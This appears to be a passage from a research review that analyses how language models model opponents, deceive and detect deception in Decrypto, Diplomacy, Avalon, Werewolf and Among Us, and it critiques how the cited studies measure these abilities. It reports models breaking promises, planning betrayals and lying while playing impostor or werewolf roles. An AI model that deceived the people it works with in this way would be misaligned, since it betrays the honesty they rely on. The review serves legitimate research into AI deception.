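- Here are the real keywords. What did you think they were before you saw them?
- Here are the real keywords. What would a second interceptor, who hasn't seen them, think they are?

The second question tests whether a model recognizes that its own belief has changed, and the third tests whether it can attribute a false belief to someone else. Lupu and colleagues used only turns where the model answered the first question incorrectly. A model passes the weak version if its later answer is anything other than the real keywords, and the strong version only if it repeats its answer to the first question.

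Most models did well on both weak tests, but none scored above 10 percent on either strong test. Even a nonsensical set of keywords would pass the weak version. The strong version may be too strict, particularly for the second interceptor. If Eve guessed that *condition* was *clean*, another player with the same hints might reasonably have guessed *tidy*. A score for how close the words are in meaning would be more informative than either version. These tests also provide little evidence about competition, because the second interceptor is neither Alice's partner nor Eve's rival.

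Lupu and colleagues report that reasoning models did significantly worse than older ones on these tests and on perspective taking, and they suggest that training on problems with definite answers may be the cause. However, Llama 3.1 70B was only slightly ahead on the weak tests, and all models did badly on the strong ones. The large difference was in how often models predicted an interception, the measure that can penalize a sensible answer. In the game itself, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were the best interceptors, and Claude 3.7 was the best decoder.

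Other research doesn't settle whether reasoning helps with theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on theory of mind tasks when the length of their reasoning was limited, but that step-by-step prompts helped other models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favorable to reasoning.

### Newer models: one hint for an ally and an adversary

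The Decrypto results come from models released by early 2025, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites them. Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, tested newer models on a simpler task with the same conflict. A model sees up to 12 words from one category, one of which is the secret, and writes a single hint of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret has to pick that hint out of six. The other five come from a program that didn't know the secret. An adversary has to pick the secret out of the word list. For the secret word *hat*, "rabbit" is a good hint, because someone who knows the secret will think of a magician's trick.

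Three other language models play the ally and the adversary. Utility measures how far the ally does better than chance, and leakage does the same for the adversary. Each hint's score is

score = utility × (1 − leakage)

The averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Source of the hint | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, best of three hints | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
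| Synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Random word | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6's hints helped its ally almost as much as people's hints did, but they led the adversary to give the secret word a probability of roughly 72 percent, compared with 39 percent for people's hints. All three frontier models scored lower than a program that just names the category in other words. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored so close to a random word that a problem with the prompt or output format may explain this better than a lack of ability, especially since the model did very well in Rocca and colleagues' test.

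The prompt makes the high leakage less surprising. It told models to hint strongly at the secret and to look for a property that sets it apart from the other words. It forbade direct synonyms but, apart from naming the party game behind the task, didn't mention an opponent who would try to guess the word. Models that gave the secret away were partly following the prompt. People were instead told to show that they knew the secret without revealing it too directly, and Avsian and Heck counted only the best of three people's hints for each word. A fairer test would tell the models about the opponent and count every human hint.

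Avsian and Heck also tried a two-step method, in which the model writes a hint for the secret and then a second hint based on the first. This cut Gemma 3's leakage from 59.2 to 26.4 and raised its score to 40.8, although its utility fell to 63.3. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 21.0 to 22.6. The method makes hints more indirect regardless of who is listening, so Gemma's gain doesn't require a better model of the adversary.

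A study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, comes closer to comparing cooperative and competitive aims. Six frontier models, including GPT-5, had to make another agent believe something true or something false. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. All six models, like people, did better when the belief was true. If competition improved performance, and misleading someone counts as competing with them, the models should have done better when the belief was false. But misleading someone may be harder, because the model has to anticipate how the other agent could discover the truth.

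## Diplomacy: promises, alliances and betrayal

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in Decrypto, the same player can be both a partner and an opponent within a few turns. Seven players each lead a European power and compete for 34 supply centers, territories that each support one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 of them wins.

Each turn starts with negotiation. Players can talk in private and promise anything, but no agreement is binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. Every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended territory fails unless another unit supports it.

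Suppose Germany has an army in Silesia and wants to take Warsaw from a Russian army. One army against one is a standoff, but if Austria's army in Galicia supports the attack, Germany wins two against one. Austria has a reason to help, because Russia threatens it too, but also a reason to break its word, because a German army in Warsaw would be next to Galicia. Germany has to predict what Austria will do this turn and when Austria will start to see Germany as the bigger threat.

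The number of supply centers is fixed, so the seven players can't all keep gaining, but two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. Diplomacy is therefore a mixed-motive game between any two players.

### Cicero's forecasts

In 2022, Meta built Cicero, which played the full game at a human level. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote its messages, and a separate planning program chose its orders. To choose well, the program had to forecast everyone else's orders. It started with an imitation model that Meta had trained on human games, which estimated from the board and the messages what a person would do. It then shifted these estimates toward orders that would benefit the player in question:

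P(order) is proportional to I(order) × exp(V(order) / λ)

*I* is the imitation model's probability for an order, *V* is the order's expected value to that player, and λ sets how closely the forecast follows human habits. Suppose people in Austria's position keep their word 80 percent of the time and attack Germany 20 percent of the time, and attacking is worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, the forecast probability of an attack rises from 20 to about 40 percent. Each order's value depends on what the other players do, so the program repeated the calculation, updating its forecasts for all of them.

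A promise from Austria would affect Cicero's forecast through the imitation model, while the value term accounts for Austria's incentive to break the promise. Cicero used the same calculation for allies and enemies.

A program can evidently play Diplomacy very well without persuading anyone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), found that Cicero owed its success mainly to better strategy and much less to its communication. Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of the game without messages, in which players can infer each other's intentions only from their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy expert Zijlstra credits Diplodocus with raising the standard of play in that version.

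### Comparing promises with orders

Cicero needed extensive training on human games. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets any language model play Diplomacy without such training. It describes the board in text, passes messages between players and submits their orders.

The researchers used it to check how often four models kept their promises when playing France, with eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the promise with France's next orders and judged whether France had kept it. These are the shares of promises that it judged broken:

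| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To give support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how their promises would constrain them, and that they kept the ones that were easy to keep and broke the ones that would have limited their freedom most.

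A simpler explanation is that the models were passive. A player who does nothing keeps a promise to stay out of a conflict but breaks a promise to attack or give support, because the judge counted failing to take a promised action as breaking the promise. Many models in the study ordered more than half of their units to stay where they were. A passive model could produce much of the pattern in the table without considering what it would lose by keeping its promises.

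The models also often wrote invalid support orders, and the prompt for writing orders didn't list the ways to support another player's units. A model could therefore have tried to keep its promise and failed.

Some of the messages counted as promises may have been only proposals. GPT-4o was instructed to include messages beginning "Let's" or "We should", so a proposal that the other player rejected could later count as a broken promise. Conditional promises were also counted, but the instructions for judging the orders didn't include checking whether the condition had been met.

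Duffy and colleagues tested the method on 50 messages with three GPT-4o judges, which agreed 84 percent of the time. The judges were copies of one model with different randomness settings, so their agreement doesn't show that people would judge the messages the same way.

### Broken promises and planned lies

A model that clearly broke a promise may not have lied, since it could have meant the promise and then changed its mind or lost track of it. In a planned lie, the model already intends to break the promise when making it. A planned lie is better evidence of opponent modeling because the liar has to expect the other player to believe the promise and act on it, whereas a model can forget a promise without any view of the other player.

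One of the published games shows how hard it is to tell whether a betrayal was planned from the start or decided on later. Kimi K2, playing France, offered Italy peace if Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded three turns later. France's private diary from the time of the invasion describes its army as well placed to threaten Italy, which shows that the attack was deliberate, but France may have decided on it long after making the offer. This case would probably not count toward the betrayal rates, because the judge compared each promise only with the orders that immediately followed.

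The harness already collects some of the evidence needed to identify planned lies. After each negotiation, the model writes a private summary, which should include the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. A researcher could compare the promise, the summary and the order. If France wrote in its summary that it wouldn't give the promised support, it had at least decided to break the promise before writing its orders. The published rates don't separate these cases from other broken promises.

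Passivity is a less convincing explanation for broken promises not to attack, because a player usually has to act to break one. Kimi K2's 49 percent in the first column therefore suggests real betrayal more strongly than the higher rates for support do. However, that column also includes promises to protect another player, which a passive player would break. The prompts also told the models to expand aggressively and seek world domination, so the rates are limited evidence of how readily models deceive in general.

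Duffy and colleagues see signs of opponent modeling in how Kimi K2 changed its behavior. In one game, it bullied a much weaker model that was playing Italy. In another, it played Turkey against OpenAI's o3 as Russia and gave up Constantinople, which it could have defended, in exchange for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking and eliminated Turkey. Kimi K2 may have recognized that o3 was a stronger player. But it was also playing a different country in a different position, and may have given in because its neighbor was threatening.

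The models' ratings of each other could provide a more direct test. After each negotiation, every model rates its relationship with each other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. In 60 to 70 percent of cases, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave another player the same rating that player gave them, while GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received more than 40 percent of the time. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since a player can know that an ally trusts it and still plan to attack. If researchers also had each model predict the rating it would receive, they could check that prediction against the other player's answer.

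### Negotiating like a person

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied how players talk to each other. They used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games between people for eight tactics:

- discussing moves
- sharing information about other players
- reasoning about past or future moves
- building rapport
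- apologizing
- giving compliments
- sharing personal thoughts
- offering reassurance

Players who used these tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centers that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. They may partly reflect how much people wrote, because longer messages contained more of every tactic. Players in strong positions may also attract more conversation. But eventual winners used more tactics than losers even when both held the same number of centers.

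Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three fairly small models write a reply to the last message. They calculated how often each model used each tactic per sentence and compared this with people's messages:

distance = √((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₈ − *h*₈)²)

Each *m* is the model's average rate for one tactic, and each *h* is the human rate. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, came closest to people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from them, especially in discussing moves and sharing information about other players. All three models had trouble matching people's use of personal thoughts and reassurance. Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages from periods when the writer's position improved brought all three closer to people.

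This distance measures style, and a model can apologize as often as people do without knowing whether its partner is upset. The models wrote single replies instead of playing full games, so Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether a more human style would help a model win. They also didn't test whether the models understood what their partners wanted. That is easier to check in bargaining over fixed items, where researchers know each side's preferences.

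### The same models in Diplomacy and Hanabi

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, tested many of the same models in both Diplomacy and Hanabi. This looks like the comparison needed to tell whether models are better with rivals than with partners. The table gives two-player Hanabi scores and the number of supply centers each model held at the end of a four-agent game of Diplomacy:

| Model | Hanabi (out of 25) | Diplomacy without messages | Diplomacy with messages |
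|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16.4 | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5.2 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.4 | 0 | 5 |

DeepSeek-R1 seems to be a strong rival in Diplomacy and a poor partner in Hanabi, but the two scores measure different things. In Hanabi, every player is a copy of the same model. In this version of Diplomacy, the tested model played Russia while GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku each controlled two of the other powers, so its result depends on how well those three played. Seven equally skilled players would average fewer than five centers each, whether beginners or experts.

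Many models also had trouble with the basics of Diplomacy. Yao and colleagues first had each model play France against six powers that neither moved nor built new units. Only o1, o1-preview and GPT-4o could finish this game, even though it had no active opponents to model. In a separate quiz, nearly all models could say where units were, but they did much worse at working out which territories a player could attack and how much support an attack would need. A low score may therefore reflect trouble understanding the board rather than poor opponent modeling.

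o1 lost seven centers when Yao and colleagues added negotiation, and they conclude that social interaction can disrupt a model's planning. However, they appear to have run only one game with messages and one without for each model, so the drop could easily be chance. o1's attacks actually succeeded more often with negotiation, 83 percent of the time compared with 44 percent.

Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern with more games. Their score combines survival, supply centers and early wins. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but its lead fell to 0.65 points with messages, which could be chance. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a model that understands its partners well could still score lower.

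Yao and colleagues also had a language model count how often messages acknowledged the other player's point of view. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this most, in 47 percent of its messages, but had the fewest centers in the table. A model can easily acknowledge a viewpoint without understanding it, and understanding it doesn't guarantee a win.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 has two Hanabi scores

In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.0 in SPIN-Bench and 14.2 in later tests by Ramesh and colleagues. They attribute the difference to an unstable testing procedure and note that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games or which deals it used.

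The SPIN-Bench Hanabi scores appear to be averages of only a few games. All but one of the 36 averages that Yao and colleagues report are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each covered five games. DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.0 with three players, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five, so its two-player score is the outlier. With so few games, one or two early losses could have greatly lowered its two-player average.

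Different prompts may also explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. When Ramesh and colleagues compared prompts with Grok-3-mini, their simplest prompt scored 2.3 points lower than SPIN-Bench's. Both studies used the same scoring rule, so that doesn't explain the gap.

### Forecasting other players' orders

A better test of opponent modeling in Diplomacy is to ask a model for the other players' orders and compare its forecast with what they did. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, did this with records of games between people who couldn't exchange messages. Each model saw the board and one player's orders, then predicted everyone else's. The last column covers only units whose orders involved the same territory as another player's:

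| Forecaster | Correct, all units | Correct, interacting units |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Each unit's most frequent order | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 10.9% |

DipNet is an older program that learned to imitate human players from many games. GPT-6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was slightly worse overall at predicting orders than a rule that always picks the order a unit receives most often in the training games.

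The test was hard for the GPT-6 models because the prompt included neither a map nor a list of legal orders. The fine-tuned model didn't get these either, but it could learn them from 20,000 training examples. The models in the table also saw no earlier turns, so they could estimate what a typical player would do in that position but had little basis for judging what this particular player wanted. Earlier turns seem to help, as a smaller fine-tuned Qwen3 model got 29.6 percent of the orders right without them and 36.1 percent with three.

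DipNet's lead also shows that a good forecast doesn't require theory of mind. DipNet forecast better than all the language models just by learning which orders people tend to give in which positions.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether messages improve forecasts in games with negotiation, by giving the models the messages that one player had sent or received that turn. On a somewhat more generous measure, accuracy rose only from 31.8 to 32.9 percent for GPT-6-Sol and from 47.0 to 47.9 percent for a fine-tuned Qwen3 model. In 44 percent of cases there were no messages, so the gain when there were some was probably closer to 2 points. The messages may have contained little about the players' plans, or the models may have been bad at telling which promises to believe. The results also don't separate allies from enemies, so it's unclear whether the models predicted one better than the other.

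Poor forecasts can make a plan look better than it is. Ni and colleagues had a program plan its orders for ten turns while GPT-6-Sol predicted how the board would change. A plan succeeded if the player ended with at least as many supply centers as it started with. In the games GPT-6-Sol predicted, 84 percent of plans succeeded. When the researchers replayed the same orders against copies of DipNet, only 40 percent did. Some plans were bound to fail in the replays because their orders couldn't adapt to what the opponents did. But when GPT-6-Sol also received the other players' orders, the success rate was about 41 percent in both the predicted games and the replays. GPT-6-Sol therefore seems to have overestimated success mostly because it mispredicted what the other players would do.

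OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where it tended to expect less aggression than its opponents showed. Models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, they predicted the opponent's next action on a numerical escalation scale, where nuclear posturing is 175 and a strategic nuclear threat is 850. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages would be easier to judge next to a simple forecast, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last action. A model could do well on calm turns and still miss the sudden escalation that matters most.

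## Avalon and Werewolf: deceiving and detecting deceivers

Avalon and Werewolf are hidden-role games, in which a minority with secret roles deceives the majority. Players have to work out who their opponents are as well as what they intend, whereas Diplomacy players know who controls each power and have to work out the others' intentions.

Werewolf alternates between night and day. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a version built for language models, two werewolves face four villagers, a seer and a doctor. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor protects one player, and the seer secretly learns one player's role. By day the survivors talk and vote on whether to exile someone. The villagers' side wins by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once their opponents no longer outnumber them.

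In Avalon, players send teams on missions. The six-player version has four good players and two evil ones. Each round, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose whether to support or sabotage the mission, which fails if anyone sabotages it. The good side wins after three successful missions, and the evil side wins after three failures.

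The werewolves know each other, and so do Avalon's evil players, so they know everyone's side from the start, while an ordinary villager or good player knows only their own.

### Merlin and the Assassin

One good player in Avalon, Merlin, also knows who is evil. If the good side completes three missions, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the good players away from evil teammates without appearing to know too much. The encoder in Decrypto has a similar problem but shares secret keywords with one listener. Merlin shares no secret with the other good players, so a remark that helps them is also a clue for the Assassin.

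In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) say that playing Merlin requires second-order reasoning, because Merlin has to consider what other players will conclude he knows. The Assassin spends the game deceiving the good players, then has to work out which of them is Merlin, who has been hiding what he knows.

The task is hard for people too. *InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded 30 six-player games between experienced human players, 22 of which reached the Assassin's guess. The Assassin identified Merlin in nine of those 22 games (41 percent), whereas a random guess among the four good players would be right 25 percent of the time. Random guessing would still get nine or more right in 22 games about 7 percent of the time, so this is only modest evidence that the Assassins could identify Merlin better than chance.

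Early language models missed much easier clues. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the 2023 benchmark AvalonBench revealed weaknesses in reasoning over many turns. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023) gives an example with Percival, a good player who knows which two players are Merlin and the evil Morgana, but not which is which. One of the two proposed a team that included the other. The proposer was almost certainly Morgana, because Merlin knows Morgana is evil and would be unlikely to choose her, but the model playing Percival didn't work this out.

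### What the missions show without any conversation

A player can learn a lot about the others' roles from the missions alone. Suppose Eve is good and plays a five-player game with Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, two of whom are evil. There are six possible evil pairs, and each of the four is in three of them, so Eve starts with a probability of 1/2 that any one of them is evil.

Alice and Bob then go on a mission, and it fails. If the game announces only the failure, Eve can rule out one pair, Carol and Dave. Alice is in three of the remaining five pairs and Carol is in two. If Eve then joins Alice and Carol on a second mission and it also fails, she can rule out Bob and Dave as well:

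| What Eve has seen | Pairs left | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dave | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| First mission failed | 5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.24 |
| Second mission failed | 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.22 |

These probabilities assume that evil players always sabotage. If they sabotage only 70 percent of the time, the first failure is more likely when Alice and Bob are both evil than when only one is, so the probability that Alice is evil rises to about 62 percent instead of 60.

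The calculation uses nothing the players said, so it is a natural baseline. A model that uses the discussion should guess roles more accurately. If it doesn't, it has either learned nothing from the discussion or failed to use the mission results.

Some models can't do the calculation. Rahimirad and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in which Alice and Bob's mission fails, then Carol and Dave's, and an outside observer has to say how likely each of the five players is to be evil. Each failed team must contain one of the two evil players, so the probability is 0 for Eve and 1/2 for everyone else. Larger models solved the puzzle, but versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to deduce that Eve must be good. The published wrong answer gives every player a probability of 0.5, on the grounds that each appears in half of the possible pairs. Even before the missions, each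 player is in only four of the ten pairs.

An even simpler baseline is to call everyone good. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, could tell which side each player was on from partial transcripts of Avalon games. Before reinforcement learning had much effect, the models were right 55 to 65 percent of the time. With two evil players, calling everyone good would be right 60 percent of the time in a five-player game and 67 percent in a six-player game. The models had therefore learned little that helps with this task by that point, though further training raised their accuracy to 69 to 78 percent.

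### Using the conversation in Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, which handles the calculation and the conversation separately, to see how much the conversation adds. A probability program tracks how likely each player is to be evil. It enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil and uses a small neural network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games without the chat. A language model reads the discussion and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same.

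GRAIL played the good side in six-player games without Merlin or other special roles. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, it won 75 percent of games on average against four kinds of evil team. In the same role, DeepSeek-R1 won 71 percent and o4-mini won 40 percent. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and stopped GRAIL from using the discussion to form its beliefs, it still won 75 percent. A good player can therefore usually beat evil language models by watching teams, votes and mission results. A model that wins at this rate may be doing the same, so its wins don't show that it detects lies.

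Rahimirad and colleagues also treated each vote on a team as a prediction of whether the team included an evil player. GRAIL's votes were more accurate than those of the other models, and o4-mini's accuracy dropped in the fifth round, when there was the most history to consider. Votes reflect a player's beliefs more directly than wins do, but this measure favors GRAIL, which always votes according to its beliefs. Another player may approve a team it distrusts to avoid stalling the game.

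In 30 games, two people played evil against a team of one person and three copies of either GRAIL or o4-mini. The good side won 67 percent of games with GRAIL and 27 percent with o4-mini. This large difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054) because there were only 15 games of each kind. GRAIL was less certain about who was evil than it had been against language models, and the discussion changed its beliefs more. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people deceive better than the models do. Part of the change may also have come from people sabotaging and voting in ways that were harder to read.

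Some failures to catch evil players had little to do with inference. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won less often as a good player than the 70-billion-parameter version, and it tended to agree when an evil player asked to join a team. Such a model might suspect the right player and still agree, which is a failure of functional theory of mind.

*InMind* tests how well models guess roles in recorded human conversations. A model reads a game round by round and assigns every player a role after each round, with later rounds counting more. It also gets a profile of how one player tends to reason, because *InMind* mainly tests whether models can pick up an individual's style. Across this and three related tasks, most of the 11 models, including GPT-4o, relied heavily on surface wording and adapted poorly as the game went on. DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better. Adding the mission-only calculation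 to this test would show how much of a model's score comes from understanding what people said.

### Lies and suspicion in Werewolf

Werewolf has no missions, so players depend more on what others say and how they vote. Zhang and colleagues found that small models identified the werewolves with 29 to 47 percent accuracy early in training. This was lower than the accuracy for identifying players' sides in Avalon, although naming a set of werewolves is a different task from putting each player on one of two sides.

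Werewolf Arena, a 2024 framework, had models bid for the chance to speak. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it scored only game results, such as wins and eliminations, so it couldn't show which statements were lies or whether anyone noticed. In *WOLF*, the speaker privately labeled each statement as honest or deceptive, while every other player judged it and gave the speaker a suspicion score. After 100 games, they concluded that models lie often but are only moderately good at detecting lies.

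The role-by-role figures make this conclusion doubtful:

| Role | Statements the speaker labeled deceptive | Average suspicion from other players |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 71% | 48% |
| Werewolf | 76% | 53% |
| Seer | 74% | 55% |
| Doctor | 69% | 61% |

Villagers called their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. Many of these labels seem to reflect hedging or caution, since the instructions counted leaving out relevant information as deception. An observer who correctly trusted a cautious villager could therefore still lose points for missing a deception. The seer and the doctor, who are on the villagers' side, attracted more suspicion than the werewolves did.

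Observers were also poor at telling which statements were deceptive. By the speakers' own labels, about 72 percent of the statements that observers flagged were deceptive, compared with 69 percent of all statements. The observers' suspicion scores had an average squared error between 0.26 and 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always giving a suspicion of 50 percent.

These numbers need caution because the paper is inconsistent. Its summary reports 7,320 statements and says that werewolves deceived in 31 percent of turns, but its detailed results cover 324 statements, of which speakers labeled 69 percent deceptive. Even if the numbers were consistent, a high rate of lying and a low rate of detection wouldn't show that models are better at deceiving, because how often a model lies doesn't measure whether anyone believes it.

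Werewolf is also one of the games on Game Arena, where Kaggle and Google DeepMind have models compete. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models that noticed when a player's votes didn't match their public claims and used the mismatch to persuade teammates. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings after Game Arena added Werewolf. The Werewolf leaderboard from January 2026 gives each model one overall rating, so it can't show whether a leading model was better at playing a werewolf or at finding one.

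In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that in a game with one hidden side, every suspicious sign points to that side, so a model that is good with language can do well without simulating its opponents' incentives. Mittal adds a third role, the Jester. In party versions of the game, a jester usually wins by getting voted out. Someone who behaves suspiciously could then be a werewolf who slipped up or a jester who wants the votes, so the other players have to consider what each would gain from behaving that way.

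### Separate ratings for deception and detection

The claim that models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception comes largely from work on the video game Among Us. Crewmates complete tasks, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is watching. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win when there are as many of them as crewmates or, in some versions, when time runs out.

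Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model two Elo ratings, the kind of rating used in chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*c − *R*i)/400))

Here *R*i is the impostor's rating and *R*c is the crewmates' average rating. If both are 1500, the impostor's expected chance of winning is 0.5, and the impostor gains 16 points for a win or loses 16 for a defeat. Deception Elo is the impostor rating, and Detection Elo is a similar rating for crewmates. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were far ahead of other models in Deception Elo but about level with them in Detection Elo. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have improved more at deception than at detection.

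Both ratings depend only on who won, so an impostor can raise its Deception Elo by killing efficiently without saying anything misleading, and a crewmate can raise its Detection Elo by finishing tasks.

Team size may also explain part of the gap. A strong model makes up half of a two-player impostor team but only a fifth of a crew of five. If its teammates are other models, its skill affects the result more when it plays an impostor. Strong models would then lead by more in Deception Elo than in Detection Elo, even if they were equally good at deceiving and detecting.

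Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what impostors say in 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2. Impostors won more often than crewmates. A language model classified 91 percent of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, and only 2 percent as outright falsehoods. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, so part of it may be how this model talks. None of the types of deception predicted who won, so the impostors' wins are poor evidence that they were good at deceiving.

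### Measuring suspicion before and after a meeting

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measures deception more directly. In the AmongUs-X benchmark, each player states how likely every other player is to be an impostor, before and after a meeting's discussion. An impostor's deception score is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it. If their average suspicion rises from 30 to 42 percent, the score is −0.12.

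All 21 models had negative deception scores when playing against copies of themselves. Suspicion of the impostor rose by an average of 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16 for Gemini 3 Pro. In games between different models, a rating based on impostor wins correlated at only 0.22 with the deception score, and at 0.47 with a measure combining survival and kills. The crewmate rating correlated at 0.81 with accuracy in identifying impostors. Ratings like those of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso may therefore give some information about detection but very little about deception.

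Mirakhor concludes that detection is solved and deception is not, which reverses the usual claim. Both halves of this conclusion go too far. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of the crewmates' beliefs, and it depends heavily on how many impostors there are. In a game with four crewmates and two impostors, a crewmate faces five others. Saying 2/5 for each of them gives an average squared error of 2/5 × 3/5 = 0.24, and so a score of 0.76. The table compares this kind of guess with the models' average scores:

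| Crewmates and impostors | Crewmates' wins | Models' detection score | Score for stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 94% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 and 1 | 92% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 and 2 | 46% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 and 2 | 65% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

The models did better than the base rate with one impostor, but with two they did no better than a player who knew only how many impostors there were. The comparison is approximate because the base rate changes as players die. If one of the four crewmates in the third row is already dead, the simple guess scores 0.75, still about the same as the models' score.

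The negative deception scores don't prove that the impostors deceived badly either. Suspicion of an impostor can rise because a witness describes what happened, and the impostor may have kept it from rising further. A fair comparison would need similar meetings in which the impostor said nothing. The simulator could also undermine the impostor's lies. It gave the impostor a false alibi after each kill, but it also checked players' claims about where they had been and could mark a claim as a lie in the listeners' prompts, so an impostor risked exposure by repeating the alibi it was given.

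### The deceivers' information advantage

The same models can look like better deceivers or better detectors depending on the rules. In Mirakhor's games with four crewmates, adding a second impostor cut the crewmates' win rate from 94 to 46 percent. A lone impostor needs three crewmates out of the game to match the number remaining, while two impostors need only two out and can also support each other in meetings and votes.

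Results in Avalon also vary from system to system when the same one plays both sides. In Rahimirad and colleagues' games, the good team won 70 percent of the time with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, 50 percent with o4-mini, and only 15 percent with GPT-4.1 using ReCon, a prompting method from *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*. These figures are imprecise because each comes from 20 games, but they don't show a general advantage for deceivers.

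When deceivers win more often, their extra information could be the reason. At the start of the five-player game, Eve has six possible evil pairs to consider, while an evil player already knows the correct pair. If Eve gives each of the other players a 1/2 probability of being evil, her average squared error is 0.25, while the evil player's is zero without any inference. The evil player can also tell immediately whether an accusation is true and which players will be useful allies in a vote. A model could therefore win more often as a deceiver even if it were worse at modeling other players.

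The deceiver knows the roles but still has to judge what the good players believe, which takes second-order reasoning when those beliefs are about what the deceiver knows or intends. The detector starts with an easier kind of question, who is on which side, but has much less information to answer it with. A difference in win rates between the two roles reflects both the kind of question and the amount of information, along with the effects of team size, kills and voting.

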